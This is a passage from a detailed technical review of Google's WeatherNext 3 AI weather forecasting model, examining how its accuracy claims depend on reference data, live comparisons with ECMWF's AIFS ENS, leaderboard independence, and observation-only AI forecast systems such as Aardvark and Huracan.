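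These objections weaken the comparison with ENS much more than the one with WeatherNext 2. Both Google models learned from ERA5 and HRES data and were trained on the CRPS, so they share most of the advantage. The objections also matter less at longer lead times. After five days, the forecast error is usually much larger than any error in the analysis, but after six hours the two can be similar in size. A difference between models' scores at six hours may therefore reflect how closely each one imitates the analysis more than how well it predicts the weather.

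The hourly scores show this directly. Their reference includes the short HRES forecasts between analyses, and the measured error changes abruptly at each new analysis, although the quality of the forecasts being scored doesn't change on that schedule.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Over mountains, AI models trained on HRES analyses clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based system when the HRES analysis was used to determine whether a heat record had occurred. They lost most of that advantage when ERA5 was used instead. Many records appeared only in the HRES analysis, and the AI models had given those a much higher probability, so forecasts that counted as successes against HRES became false alarms against ERA5.

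Scoring models against their training data can even rank them in the wrong order. Pfreundschuh and colleagues trained one version of their model on MERRA-2 rain and an otherwise identical one on NASA's IMERG estimate. Each version did best against its own training data, and when each was scored that way, the MERRA-2 version did much better over the first 30 hours. But when both were scored against American ground radar, the IMERG version was better at every lead time.

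Results for wind near the ground call for similar caution. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared ENS with AIFS ENS, ECMWF's analysis-trained AI ensemble, at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. ENS was substantially better at every lead time. Its finer grid, about 9 kilometres against 30, must explain some of this, and a statistical correction removed much of the difference. Still, an AI model can learn analyses very well and forecast less accurately than a physics-based model at real stations.

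Google's tests against instruments cover rain, cyclones and conditions near the ground. They don't include weather balloons, which measure temperature, humidity and wind at the heights where the images seem to help. Balloon readings also go into the analysis, so they aren't fully independent of it, but they would be a much better check than the analysis on whether the humidity gain is real.

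## The 2024 test scored against stations, radar, rain gauges and cyclone records

Rasp and colleagues also scored the 2024 forecasts against weather stations, three sources of rain data and cyclone records. These tests don't treat errors in the analysis as the truth. But WeatherNext 3 was trained on some of these datasets, and most cover only part of the world.

Every test used a model that had not been trained on 2024 weather. Google checked its design choices with an earlier version trained on data through 2022, so it probably didn't tune the model to 2024 either.

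### Temperature, humidity and wind at airports

The published station scores are for the held-out METAR stations, probably at about 250 airports. A station measures the air at a single spot, so these scores depend on local conditions that a grid cell averages out.

At short lead times, the station output's temperature forecasts had a CRPS up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than ENS's. The gain over ENS was similar for relative humidity, which WeatherNext 2 doesn't forecast near the ground.

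If the station output mainly removes local errors, that would explain why the gain is largest at short lead times. Suppose a forecast for an airport has a typical local error of 1.2 degrees, because the airport is more sheltered than the grid cell around it, and a separate error of 1 degree in predicting the weather itself. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine to √(1.2² + 1²), or about 1.6 degrees. Halving the local error reduces the total to about 1.2 degrees, a 25% improvement. By day ten the weather error might be 3 degrees, and halving the local error would then reduce the total by only about 5%.

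Some of the early gain probably comes from better spread. WeatherNext 3 also forecasts temperature on its 0.1-degree grid, with HRES data as the training target. At stations, this gridded output has an unusually high CRPS in the first hours. Its members all start close to the analysis, so they differ little from one another even where the analysis differs from the station. If two members both give 19 degrees and the station reads 20, the CRPS is 1 degree. Members at 18 and 20 have the same average but score 0.5. The station output was trained on real station readings, so its spread can reflect the typical size of its errors from the first hour.

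The researchers measured overfitting in the station output by comparing its scores at training stations and held-out stations. One group might be easier to forecast, so the comparison needs a control. ENS and WeatherNext 2, which never learned from station readings, did slightly worse at the training stations, so those stations happened to be a little harder to forecast. The station output did about equally well in both groups for temperature, and slightly better at the training stations for humidity. It had therefore overfitted, but only by a few percent. Scores at airports are still a poor guide to accuracy in mountain valleys and remote regions.

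Google used wind readings only for testing, so the wind forecasts come from the ordinary gridded output. Their CRPS was about 5% lower at early lead times. Wind readings are noisy, and even a perfect forecast of the average wind over a grid cell would have a substantial error against them. The 5% reduction is therefore a larger share of the error that better forecasting could remove. If noise accounts for 0.8 metres per second of a CRPS of 1.0, for example, that share is a quarter.

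### Three references for rain

No single source measures rain well everywhere. The table lists the three sources that Rasp and colleagues used and, for each, the largest reduction in CRPS they report relative to WeatherNext 2 and ENS. All three reductions are for early lead times.

| Reference | What it measures | Where | Link to training | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG Final | Satellite estimate, 6-hour totals | Nearly the whole globe | Training target | 60% |
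| MRMS | Ground radar corrected with gauges, 6-hour totals | Contiguous United States | Not used | 30% |
| Rain gauges | Water collected at one point, 24-hour totals | Land, mostly outside the tropics | Not used directly | 10% |

The 60% figure is the least independent. WeatherNext 3's IMERG output was trained to reproduce this reference, and its PARDIG output shares a network with the IMERG output. WeatherNext 2 and ENS had no such training, so any bias in IMERG, such as smoothing out heavy showers, favours WeatherNext 3 over them.

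The three tests also differ in more than their independence. MRMS (Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor) combines about 180 American radars. The analysis already draws on plenty of observations over the United States, so there may be less room for improvement there than over a tropical ocean. Radar also has its own errors, because it infers rain from the strength of an echo. The researchers left out areas where the radar data are poor.

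The gauge test uses 24-hour rainfall totals instead of six-hour ones. If a model forecasts a storm for 3 p.m. and it arrives at 9 p.m., two six-hour totals are wrong but the total for the day can be right. Better timing therefore improves six-hour scores more than 24-hour scores. Gauge readings are also noisy, like wind readings, because a shower can soak one gauge and miss another a few kilometres away, and no forecast for a whole grid cell can predict which. Both effects make the 10% figure smaller than it would be for a six-hour average over a grid cell.

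The location of the gauges probably lowers it further. Shalev and colleagues tested PARDIG itself against 36,678 gauges from the same data service. Only 2,841 of them, under 8%, were within 30 degrees of the equator, a band that covers half of the Earth's surface. PARDIG's critical success index, which measures how well it locates rain, was 52% higher than IMERG's in that band and 27% higher at higher latitudes. If the forecasts follow the same pattern, an average over all gauges gives too little weight to the places where WeatherNext 3 improves most.

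The radar figure of up to 30% is probably the best guide to the early gain for six-hour totals over the United States. There is no comparably good figure for the tropics.

The "early lead times" include the first six-hour total, which covers a period that is over before users get the forecast. WeatherNext 3 has satellite images for most of that period, so it is partly estimating the rain under clouds in those images. The *WeatherNext 3* paper doesn't state in its text which lead time gives each maximum. If the 60% comes from the first total, it has little practical value.

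### Google's figure of up to 50%

Google's announcement repeats the paper's three figures. It also promises "up to 50% more accurate precipitation forecasts" for people planning a day or more ahead, but doesn't name a reference or an error measure.

Google's benchmark page reports what looks like the same result in more detail, with a Brier score and CRPS up to 50% lower than those of physics-based forecasts when measured against IMERG. If it is the same result, the headline figure relies on the least independent reference. The figure may be lower than the paper's 60% because it leaves out the first day. It is also a maximum, so most forecasts will improve by less. The radar and gauge results are more relevant to someone in Chicago.

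The announcement also claims that forecasts improve most in regions where they have been less reliable. PARDIG's results in the tropics make this plausible, but the paper doesn't break down its rain forecast scores by region.

### The PARDIG and IMERG outputs compared

Of WeatherNext 3's two satellite-based rain outputs, the IMERG output has the lower CRPS against IMERG, while the PARDIG output does against radar. The two are about equal against 24-hour gauge totals.

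The radar result should count for more than the IMERG one because neither output was trained on ground radar. The PARDIG output also has better Brier scores for six-hour totals at gauges. Its advantage seems to be in predicting where and when rain falls within a day, which daily totals partly hide.

Users receive both forecasts and a third learned from HRES totals, and have to choose among them. Google's developer guide labels the PARDIG output "experimental", but on this evidence it is the best of the three for short periods, at least over the United States.

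### Better targets or satellite images?

Comparing the rain outputs also gives a rough idea of how much of the gain comes from better training targets and how much from satellite images. Both the PARDIG and HRES-trained outputs use the images, so the images alone can't explain the 30% gap that Shalev and colleagues found between them when scored against American radar.

The PARDIG output's lead over the older models against the same radar is also at most about 30%. If the older model's CRPS is 100 and the PARDIG output's is 70, the HRES-trained output must also be at about 100, since 70 is 30% below 100. An output with the new images, the larger network and the finer grid but the old training target would then be no better than the older model, and nearly all of the early gain against radar would come from the new training target.

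This calculation is rough because the two 30% figures may refer to different lead times, and the low training weight of HRES rain probably widened the gap between the outputs. The effect of the images may also depend on the target, since an output trained to forecast HRES drizzle can't show the images' full value.

The station results support the same conclusion. The station output had a substantially lower error than the same network's gridded temperature output. Both have the satellite images, so the difference must come from the station readings and from the way the station output uses position and elevation. The comparison of hourly and six-hourly starts is still better evidence that the images help, but the 2 to 3 hours gained there are a much smaller effect than the change of target.

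WeatherNext 3 had no new observational target for wind, so that can't explain the 5% improvement in its wind forecasts. The finer grid, the larger network and the satellite images could all have contributed.

### Mostly a gain in light rain

The researchers also used the Brier score to test forecasts of at least 0.2, 1 and 4 mm of rain in six hours. The PARDIG output's improvement over WeatherNext 2 was largest at the lowest amounts, where the question is mainly whether it rains at all.

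One would expect this from a model that no longer copies HRES drizzle. Suppose the old model gives a 50% chance of at least 0.2 mm in situations where that much rain falls only 20% of the time. Its average Brier score is 0.2 × (0.5 − 1)² + 0.8 × 0.5², or 0.25. Lowering the forecast to 20% reduces the score to 0.16, a 36% improvement, although the new forecast is no better at telling wet days from dry ones.

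A weather service could get some of this gain by correcting the rain probabilities of an existing ensemble. As with temperature, a service that already does this should expect a smaller improvement.

### No test of extreme rain

The rain tests go no higher than 4 mm in six hours, about what falls on an ordinary wet afternoon, so they provide no evidence on the rain that causes floods. Rasp and colleagues write that heavier rain is too rare to score reliably and leave it for future work.

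That objection is reasonable for long lead times but less convincing for the first few days. Ten days ahead, the forecast probability of very heavy rain at any one place is nearly always close to zero, and so is every model's Brier score. But when Shalev and colleagues selected gauges for a test of heavier rain, 26,957 had recorded 4 mm or more in an hour at least 50 times between 2018 and 2023. That is more than 1.3 million cases, or about 220,000 a year. Many belong to the same storms, so the number of independent cases is far smaller, but it should be enough for a useful test well above 4 mm in six hours.

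PARDIG represents heavy rain better than the other training targets do, which gives some reason for optimism. For rainfall of at least 25 mm in an hour over the United States, its critical success index is 0.12, compared with 0.01 for both IMERG Final and HRES. During the July 2025 floods in Kerr County, Texas, its index for at least 15 mm in an hour was 0.29, compared with 0.08 for IMERG Final.

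Even so, 0.12 is low. PARDIG also makes its estimates from images of the storm itself, whereas a forecast has to predict where the storm will be. A better target makes WeatherNext 3 more likely to learn to forecast extreme rain, but Google hasn't shown that it has learned to.

### Calibration

A rain forecast is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it rains. When the forecast probability is 70%, it should rain about 70% of the time. If it rains only half the time, the forecast is overconfident.

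For forecasts of at least 1 mm of rain in six hours, the PARDIG output was better calibrated than WeatherNext 2 and ENS, which were both overconfident. Its calibration also stayed stable for all 15 days. ENS was particularly overconfident six hours into the forecast, probably because a physics-based model needs a few hours after it starts to develop realistic rain.

This result is valuable to anyone who acts on probabilities, such as a farmer who sprays only when the chance of rain is below 20%. But the published calibration results use IMERG as the reference, which again gives WeatherNext 3 an advantage because it trained on IMERG. The same check against radar or gauges would be more convincing.

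### Tropical cyclones

Cyclone forecasts are scored against IBTrACS, the archive that also supplies the training data. The comparison between WeatherNext 3 and WeatherNext 2 is fair because both models were trained on this archive and the 2024 records were not used in training.

Rasp and colleagues included storms from every ocean basin, but only at times when both models forecast the storm and IBTrACS classed it as tropical or subtropical. Both models are therefore scored on the same cases. This selection leaves out false alarms and storms that either model missed, so the scores don't measure how well WeatherNext 3 predicts that a cyclone will form.

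The researchers also allowed for the delay in delivery. For a forecaster working at 12 UTC, they used the 06 UTC forecast and corrected it with the storm data available in real time.

WeatherNext 3's ensemble average had slightly but consistently lower errors than WeatherNext 2's for a storm's track and highest wind. The gain was larger for the extent of 34-knot winds one to three days ahead. Some of that larger gain might come from a change in how Google treats missing wind radii in the training data, rather than from the satellite images. Even a small gain is respectable, because WeatherNext 2 was already among the best AI models for cyclones.

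WeatherNext 3's ensemble spread is a weakness. In a good ensemble, the members typically differ from their average by as much as that average differs from what happened. If the average wind forecast is usually off by 20 knots but the members differ from it by only 14, the ratio of spread to error is 0.7 instead of 1. WeatherNext 3 generally had too little spread for wind speed and storm size, and less than WeatherNext 2. For position, its ratio was slightly worse than WeatherNext 2's at short lead times and slightly better at longer ones.

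Too little spread matters most for unlikely but dangerous outcomes. A port authority might close its port at a 10% chance of hurricane-force winds. If the ensemble members are too close together, the forecast can show a 3% chance instead, even though the average forecast has improved. Rasp and colleagues suggest that the larger network may have overfitted the cyclone data. That is plausible, since there is far less data on cyclones than on ordinary weather.

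### Faults in individual forecasts

The scores so far treat each place and time separately or use the ensemble average, so they can miss faults in individual members, each of which should show the weather developing realistically over the whole globe. In WeatherNext 3, these faults are the hexagonal mesh patterns, the global warm or cold bias in station temperatures, and the jumps between six-hour steps. The hexagonal patterns are stronger in the PARDIG output than in the IMERG output. The jumps are largest in the station output, smaller in the rain outputs, and not noticeable in the hourly gridded analysis variables.

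These faults can survive training because the CRPS compares the ensemble members with the truth at one point at a time. Suppose two towns each have an even chance of 10 or 12 degrees. In one ensemble, one member has 10 degrees in both towns and the other has 12 in both. In a second ensemble, one member has 10 in the first town and 12 in the second, and the other member has the reverse. Each town's CRPS is the same in both ensembles, so it can't be used to tell which ensemble has the right relationship between the towns. But the average over the two towns is 10 or 12 in the first ensemble and always 11 in the second.

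The global bias is an extreme case of members varying together. A member's random numbers apply to the whole globe, so making every station a little warmer or colder is probably an easy way for the network to produce the right spread at each one. If a member is 0.4 degrees too warm at hour 12 and, with new random numbers, 0.3 degrees too cold at hour 13, it has a false drop of 0.7 degrees everywhere. The next step can't smooth this out because it doesn't take the station forecasts as input.

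Whether the faults matter depends on how someone uses the ensemble:

| Use | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Chance of frost in one town at 6 a.m. | Little |
| Median temperature in one town, hour by hour | Little |
| Fastest hourly change in temperature, taken from each member | False jumps every six hours |
| Range of possible average temperatures for a country | Too wide, because errors in a member don't cancel out |
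| Map of rain in a single member | Hexagonal patterns |
| Map of average rain over all members | Weaker patterns, and weaker still with the median |

The members are realistic in many other respects. Forecasts of wind speed and 24-hour rain totals do well, even though training scores the two wind components separately and a 24-hour total has to combine several six-hour steps. Rasp and colleagues believe the PARDIG patterns stand out more because that output makes sharper forecasts.

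Flood forecasters need the total rain over a river basin, which depends on how rain at neighbouring points varies together. To test this, the researchers scored the average and maximum six-hour rain over patches of different sizes against IMERG. The PARDIG output's advantage over ENS did not systematically shrink as the patches grew. This is encouraging, but ENS scores poorly against IMERG because of its drizzle, so the PARDIG output could keep its advantage even if its rain patterns were somewhat unrealistic. The paper reports no such test for station temperatures, where the global bias should do the most harm.

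## Live forecasts since July 2026 and outside evaluations

The 2024 tests forecast past weather using data that had already arrived. In live use, an analysis can come late, an hour of satellite images can be missing, and ECMWF can change the system that makes the analyses. Nobody can tune a model to the weather in a live test either, because it hasn't happened yet.

Google ran something close to a live test before the release. Rasp and colleagues compared forecasts from the operational feeds of WeatherNext 3, WeatherNext 2 and AIFS ENS version 2, which ECMWF had introduced in May. They added ENS for some comparisons. The forecasts started at 00 and 12 UTC from 1 July to 11 August 2026.

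The paper calls the test "quasi-real time", which is about right. Google trained the production model on data up to 30 June, so it can hardly have finished training by 1 July and probably made the first few days' forecasts retrospectively. Lead times are also counted from nominal initialization, so the scores leave out delivery delays. This makes little difference to the comparison with AIFS ENS, because its complete forecasts come out within about five minutes of WeatherNext 3's. The paper gives no figures for late or missing runs, and the test didn't cover the hourly runs between 00 and 12 UTC.

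### Results against AIFS ENS

AIFS ENS is a demanding rival. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the errors of ECMWF's AI forecasting system are 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based model in the medium range, for most variables. WeatherNext 3 did better still:

| Forecast | Reference | WeatherNext 3 compared with AIFS ENS |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-air variables | Analyses | About 10% lower error on average in the first week |
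| Surface variables on the grid | Analysis | Much lower error, partly because of the choice of reference |
| Temperature and humidity | Held-out airport stations | Much lower error from the station output |
| Wind at 10 metres | Held-out airport stations | About 5% lower error |
| Six-hour rain | American radar | Lower error from the PARDIG output, but noisy |
| Six-hour and 24-hour rain | Rain gauges | Much lower error from both satellite-trained outputs |

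If errors grow by about 5% every six hours, as they did in the medium range in 2024, a model with 10% lower error can forecast roughly half a day further ahead with the same accuracy.

The rain results have an advantage over those for 2024 because the researchers used only radar and gauges, and WeatherNext 3 trained on neither. NASA had not yet published IMERG Final for the summer. AIFS ENS did well against WeatherNext 2 and ENS at the gauges, so WeatherNext 3's lead there isn't due to comparison with a weak model.

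The live scores probably understate how well ENS forecasts conditions near the ground, because they use its free public data, which come on a 0.25-degree grid, much coarser than the one ECMWF runs it on.

### A different analysis for each model

The researchers scored upper-air forecasts from the two leading models, WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS, against different references. They compared WeatherNext 3 with the HRES analysis, converted directly to the 0.25-degree grid, and AIFS ENS with the starting state of its own control forecast, the one ensemble member with no added perturbation. Both references come from the same ECMWF fields, but ECMWF first converts the AIFS version to that model's coarser native grid.

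This is a reasonable way to be fair to AIFS ENS. Suppose the two versions differ by 0.6 degrees at a mountain grid point. AIFS ENS would start with an error of 0.6 degrees if it were scored against the HRES version. If its weather error after one day were 0.5 degrees, and unrelated to the mismatch, its total error would be √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 degrees. After a week, with a weather error of 3 degrees, the mismatch would add only about 2%.

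The remaining bias in the upper-air comparison may slightly favour AIFS ENS, because passing its reference through a coarser grid probably smooths it and makes it easier to predict. The difference in ensemble size hardly matters, since for well-calibrated ensembles, having 64 members instead of 51 lowers the ordinary CRPS by only about 0.4%.

The surface comparison is less fair because the researchers interpolated the AIFS ENS forecasts to 0.1 degrees and scored them against the HRES analysis. When they rescored the forecasts against AIFS ENS's own starting state at 0.25 degrees, the errors dropped substantially. WeatherNext 3 was still ahead on most variables and lead times, but the size of its surface lead depends heavily on the reference. The station scores avoid this problem because station measurements aren't tied to either grid.

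### Six weeks of one summer

The live test has 84 start times, compared with 732 in 2024. Those 84 starts amount to fewer independent tests, because a ten-day heatwave affects 20 consecutive starts but is still one event. Rasp and colleagues warn against over-interpreting the smaller signals. A lead of about 10% across all the upper-air variables is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of 1 or 2% for one variable could easily disappear in another month.

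Most airport stations are in the northern hemisphere, where the test covered only high summer. It therefore provides little evidence about forecasts of snow, winter storms or the cold air that collects in valleys on long nights, where station forecasts can gain or lose the most accuracy. The radar covers only the contiguous United States, where much of the July rain comes from scattered thunderstorms. The test also has no cyclone scores.

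### Brightband's leaderboard

Google bases its claim that WeatherNext 3 is the "most advanced and accurate global weather model to date" on live evaluations by Brightband, a startup that develops AI weather forecasts. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* is a public leaderboard that ranks AI and physics-based models, scores them daily and provides an open toolkit.

Gear Live's *Google’s WeatherNext 3 Redraws the Forecast Every Hour* (2026), published the day after the release, confirmed that Brightband listed WeatherNext 3 as the new leader, and Gizmodo also reported that it ranked first. But Google does not give the scores, test period, variables or list of rivals. Gear Live adds only that Brightband scores the models against real observations as each forecast cycle completes. The lead could therefore be 10% or half a percent, and it could depend on which variables count towards the ranking.

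Brightband's ranking at launch must have used forecasts from before the release, which Brightband could have received early or taken from Google's archive. If it scored the production model, any fair test had to start after 30 June, when the training data end. That leaves at most nine weeks, mostly the same weeks as in Google's own test, so Brightband would have checked Google's result on nearly the same weather.

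Google calls the evaluation independent but doesn't say who paid for it. The *WeatherNext 3* paper acknowledges Julian Green, Daniel Rothenberg and Ryan Keisler without giving their affiliations or saying why they are thanked. Brightband's team page lists three co-founders with those names, respectively its chief executive, head of data and weather, and chief scientist. According to INSEAD's *Julian Green (MBA'98J)*, Green is a former director at Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects. NeuronFeed mentions Rothenberg's experience at Google Research.

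These links are worth knowing about, but they are weak grounds for suspicion. Anyone who scores a model around its release will probably talk to the people who built it. Brightband also has commercial reasons not to flatter Google. Insurance Journal's *Ex-Google Executive’s Startup to Use AI to Forecast the Weather* (2024) reported that the company had raised $10 million from investors led by Prelude Ventures and planned a paid product alongside an open-source model trained on raw observations. The open toolkit is a better safeguard than either company's assurances if outsiders can use it to repeat the scoring.

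### Competing claims and other leaderboards

Three months before Google made a similar claim, WindBorne's *What’s New in WeatherMesh-6* (2026) called that model the most skilful medium-range forecasting model to date, with errors up to 32% lower than those of ECMWF's AI ensemble and up to 38% lower than those of its physics-based ensemble. These figures aren't directly comparable to Google's 10% because they are maxima rather than averages and measure the error of the ensemble mean rather than the CRPS. They also cover July 2025 to March 2026, before ECMWF introduced AIFS ENS version 2.

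Google left WeatherMesh-6 out of the live test, so the results support the claim that WeatherNext 3 beats ECMWF's AI ensemble, but not that it beats every other model.

Another public leaderboard, VIDRAFT's *Global Weather Model Leaderboard* (2026), doesn't include WeatherNext 3, so it can't settle the matter. It scores nine forecasting systems in 24 cities on daily maximum and minimum temperature, strongest wind and total rain. It compares them only on cases they all forecast, so that no system benefits from skipping difficult days. But one of the nine systems is VIDRAFT's own. The leaderboard also scores its live forecasts against ERA5, so it still has the problems of reanalysis.

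### Severe weather and hurricanes

Brightband also works on Extreme Weather Bench, a separate benchmark for severe storms. A leaderboard for everyday weather doesn't measure how well a model forecasts these. Slides from the National Academies (2025) describe the benchmark as a community-driven set of case studies with data, metrics and code, and the contributors include researchers from ECMWF and NOAA.

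Gear Live cites two studies as reasons for caution. Zhongwei Zhang of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and colleagues tested three AI models on record-breaking weather in 2020, with about 160,000 cases of record heat, 53,000 of record wind and 33,000 of record cold. All three models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much. The researcher Erich Fischer called the findings a warning shot against replacing physics-based models too quickly. In the other study, Avantika Gori of Rice University and colleagues ran two AI models on about 200 tropical cyclones and found that they predicted the storms' tracks well but their intensity and structure less reliably.

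Neither study tested WeatherNext 3, and their results apply to it only partly. The three models in the study of record-breaking weather each produce a single forecast, whereas an ensemble can give a record some probability even when its average falls short. WeatherNext 3 also learned from records of past cyclones, which should help most with forecasting intensity. Gear Live concluded that the burden of proof stays with the new model until forecasters have used it for a full season, and that still seems right.

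The official hurricane results so far are for an earlier Google model, WeatherNext-Cyclones. Rasp and colleagues cite the US National Hurricane Center's report on the 2025 season as evidence that this model set a new standard in live forecasting. Google DeepMind's claim of an extra day of warning also refers to WeatherNext-Cyclones. WeatherNext 2 forecasts cyclones about equally well, and WeatherNext 3 was slightly better than WeatherNext 2 in 2024, so there is good reason to expect WeatherNext 3 to perform well. The 2026 Atlantic season will be only a partial test, because WeatherNext 3 was released to the public about halfway through it.

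Outside checks of the previous model also cover severe thunderstorms. By April 2026, *Medium-range Real-time AI NWP Convective Hazard Forecasts*, from UCAR, the US research organisation that manages the National Center for Atmospheric Research, had added WeatherNext 2's ensemble mean to a daily comparison with storm reports and official watches. The same check on WeatherNext 3 would be especially useful because hourly satellite images should matter most for fast-growing storms.

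### When ECMWF changes its system

WeatherNext 3 needs ECMWF data for every forecast, so an ECMWF upgrade affects it within hours. ECMWF introduced a substantial upgrade, cycle 50r1, on 12 May 2026. The previous upgrade had barely improved some variables, including dewpoint and cloud cover, both of which WeatherNext 3 takes as inputs. ECMWF expected cycle 50r1 to bring large improvements in some of them.

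A better analysis can make an AI forecast worse at first. Suppose the old analysis gave dewpoints 1 degree too low, and the network learned that storms break out when the analysis shows 17 degrees, which really means 18. If an upgrade removes the error, 17 degrees in the analysis will really mean 17, and the network will forecast storms on days that are slightly too dry for them.

Google trained on 162 days of data from ECMWF's new system instead of 50 by including trial data from before the switch. This is only about 4% of the period for which Google uses HRES data, and none of it falls between July and December. WeatherNext 3 therefore made forecasts during its first autumn with the new system without having been trained on any autumn data from it.

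WeatherNext 2 was not trained on any data from cycle 50r1. The paper gives two different end dates for its training data, the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, but both precede the upgrade. During the live test, WeatherNext 2 still roughly matched AIFS ENS on temperature at stations and did slightly better on wind, so the upgrade evidently didn't severely degrade its forecasts. How much accuracy it lost is unknown. Google could easily find out by taking the version of WeatherNext 3 it trained only to the end of 2025 and running it over the same six weeks, which would show what the newer data added.

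If an analysis were missing, Google could in principle substitute a longer HRES forecast from an earlier run. But the network trained only on HRES forecasts up to five hours ahead, and the paper describes no such fallback.

### When a satellite fails or changes

Losing all the satellite images would remove most of the benefit of hourly forecasts. The 09 UTC run, for example, would contain no observations newer than those in the 06 UTC analysis. The 15-day forecasts would probably degrade much less, because the analysis would still supply the winds, temperatures and humidity.

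A single satellite is more likely to fail, and the effect is harder to judge. Japan's two satellites share almost the same position, so one can replace the other. Over the Indian Ocean, losing Meteosat-9 could leave a gap or force Google to use neighbouring satellites at a steep angle. For the years before 2016, Google blanked out entire images, which prepares the model poorly for an image missing only one region. The archive may contain some real outages of this kind, but the paper reports no test of them.

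Faulty images could do more damage than missing ones. If a sensor drifts and makes cloud tops look 5 degrees too cold, the network may treat ordinary clouds as taller storms. In addition to the quality control in its assimilation, ECMWF monitors incoming observations, detects anomalies and works with international partners on data quality (Snell, 2026, *Behind every forecast*). The *WeatherNext 3* paper describes no comparable check on the live mosaic, so Google's users cannot assess its quality control from the paper.

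Planned replacements should be easier to handle, because the network was trained on images from several generations of satellites. A new instrument could still differ from all of them. ECMWF studies the likely effect of new observations before they exist, as *Building tomorrow’s weather and climate observing systems* (Snell, 2026) explains. Google could start much more simply by blanking out one satellite at a time in past forecasts and measuring how much accuracy is lost in the region that satellite covers.

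## Experiments with models that need no analysis

WeatherNext 3 depends on ECMWF's analysis because Google chose to keep it. Other groups have built AI weather models that run without one. Some of these models predate WeatherNext 3 and were also trained without a reanalysis, although nearly all the leading earlier global models relied on one.

The first models to forecast directly from observations predicted rain over a single region. Google's MetNet, published in 2020, used radar and satellite images to forecast rain over the United States up to eight hours ahead. In 2021 DeepMind followed with a model that used British radar. MetNet-3, from 2023, combined observations with analyses, as WeatherNext 3 does. These regional models can't forecast far ahead because weather from outside their region soon moves in.

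*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) introduced ObsCast, which makes a regional analysis and short-range forecasts without any data from a physics-based model, even in training.

Global systems came later. A team led by the University of Cambridge posted a preprint on Aardvark Weather in April 2024. A few months later, *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (McNally, Lessig and colleagues, 2024) described ECMWF's more radical plan to do without reanalysis in training as well. By the end of that year ECMWF had a working model, GraphDOP. *Learning from nature* (2025) calls it the first skilful global medium-range model trained only on observations.

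### Two ways to remove the analysis

Most of these global systems replace data assimilation with a neural network. The network turns recent observations into a gridded state of the atmosphere, and an AI forecast model starts from that state. No physics-based model runs when the system makes a live forecast, but the network is usually trained to match ERA5, which was itself produced with a physics-based model.

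ECMWF's direct observation prediction (AI-DOP) also removes that step. The network learns to predict future observations from past ones, so it needs no gridded target from a physics-based model.

| System | What it learns to produce | Reanalysis in training? | Grid spacing | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aardvark Weather | The ERA5 state, then forecasts | Yes | 1.41° | 2018 |
| Huracan | The ERA5 state, then forecasts | Yes | 1° | 2024 |
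| HealDA | The ERA5 state only | Yes | About 1° | 2022 |
| GraphDOP | Future observations | Only in a quality check | About 1° internally | June 2022 |
| AIFS-DOP | Future observations, on a grid | No | About 1° | 1981 to 2022 |

The *WeatherNext 3* paper also lists WindBorne's WeatherMesh-6 among the systems that produce an analysis from observations. That would put WeatherMesh-6 with the first three and implies that its training used an analysis as a target.

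GraphDOP's quality check is a small exception because it uses ERA5, a reanalysis. According to *GraphDOP* (2024), ECMWF compared some conventional observations, such as station readings, with ERA5 and discarded gross outliers. ECMWF expects to be able to remove this dependence later. Google filters its station readings in much the same way.

### Aardvark and Huracan

Aardvark runs three networks in sequence. The first estimates the current state of the atmosphere, the second moves it forward a day at a time, and the third turns the result into forecasts for weather stations. The inputs include land stations, ships, weather balloons, microwave and infrared sounders, and a composite of geostationary images. Vaughan, Markou and colleagues (2024) estimate in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* that these inputs amount to about 8% of the observations available to a physics-based system.

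The test compared Aardvark's forecasts for 2018 with those of HRES and GFS, the main American global model, using ERA5 as the reference. Aardvark beat GFS at every lead time for temperature at two metres and for sea-level pressure. It overtook HRES on day five of the forecast for humidity about 3 kilometres up, and on day eight for temperature about 1.5 kilometres up. It had larger errors than both physics-based models out to day eight for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern.

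Aardvark's better scores than HRES at long lead times overstate its advantage. If a forecast puts a storm 300 kilometres from where it occurs, the usual error measure penalizes both the predicted storm and the missed one, so a blurred forecast with no distinct storm can score better. Aardvark's training rewards such blurring at long lead times, and its forecasts are visibly smoother than ERA5.

A later paper, *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, turned Aardvark into an ensemble, which handles uncertainty better. This improved the average forecast by 4.2%, but the system still performed worse than ECMWF's ensemble.

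The station results are better evidence for Aardvark. Vaughan and colleagues gave HRES a separate statistical correction at each station, which Google didn't do for the competitors in its station tests. Aardvark's temperature forecasts were competitive with corrected HRES over the United States and Europe, and better at all lead times over West Africa and the Pacific. But Aardvark had trained on earlier readings from the same stations, so this test doesn't measure how well it would do at a new location.

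Microsoft's Huracan has the satellite input most similar to WeatherNext 3's. It takes hourly geostationary images in 11 channels, matched to those of the Meteosat imager, though only on a 1-degree grid. It also uses data from microwave and infrared sounders, land stations, balloons and radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. Every six hours it combines the new observations with its own previous forecast, as conventional assimilation does.

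Ni, Weyn and colleagues (2025) compared Huracan with ENS on 100 start dates in 2024. Huracan's CRPS was lower than that of ENS, or no more than 2% higher, in 559 of 697 combinations of variable and lead time (80.2%). It did best on temperature and humidity and was slightly behind ENS on geopotential, which is used to calculate the height of pressure surfaces.

To find out how much of Huracan's performance came from a good forecast model, the Huracan paper also tests a hybrid that starts a closely related AI forecast model from ECMWF's ensemble of analyses. Huracan was as good as the hybrid or better in 65.1% of combinations. Taken at face value, that would mean a learned analysis is already about as useful as ECMWF's, even though ECMWF's used observations up to three hours newer.

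This is hard to accept because Ni and colleagues scored each system against its own analysis, and Huracan's analysis is the average of 48 ensemble members, which smooths out detail. If two neighbouring places are at 18 and 22 degrees and a blurred analysis gives 20 for both, a forecast of 20 for both gets a perfect score even though it is 2 degrees wrong in each place.

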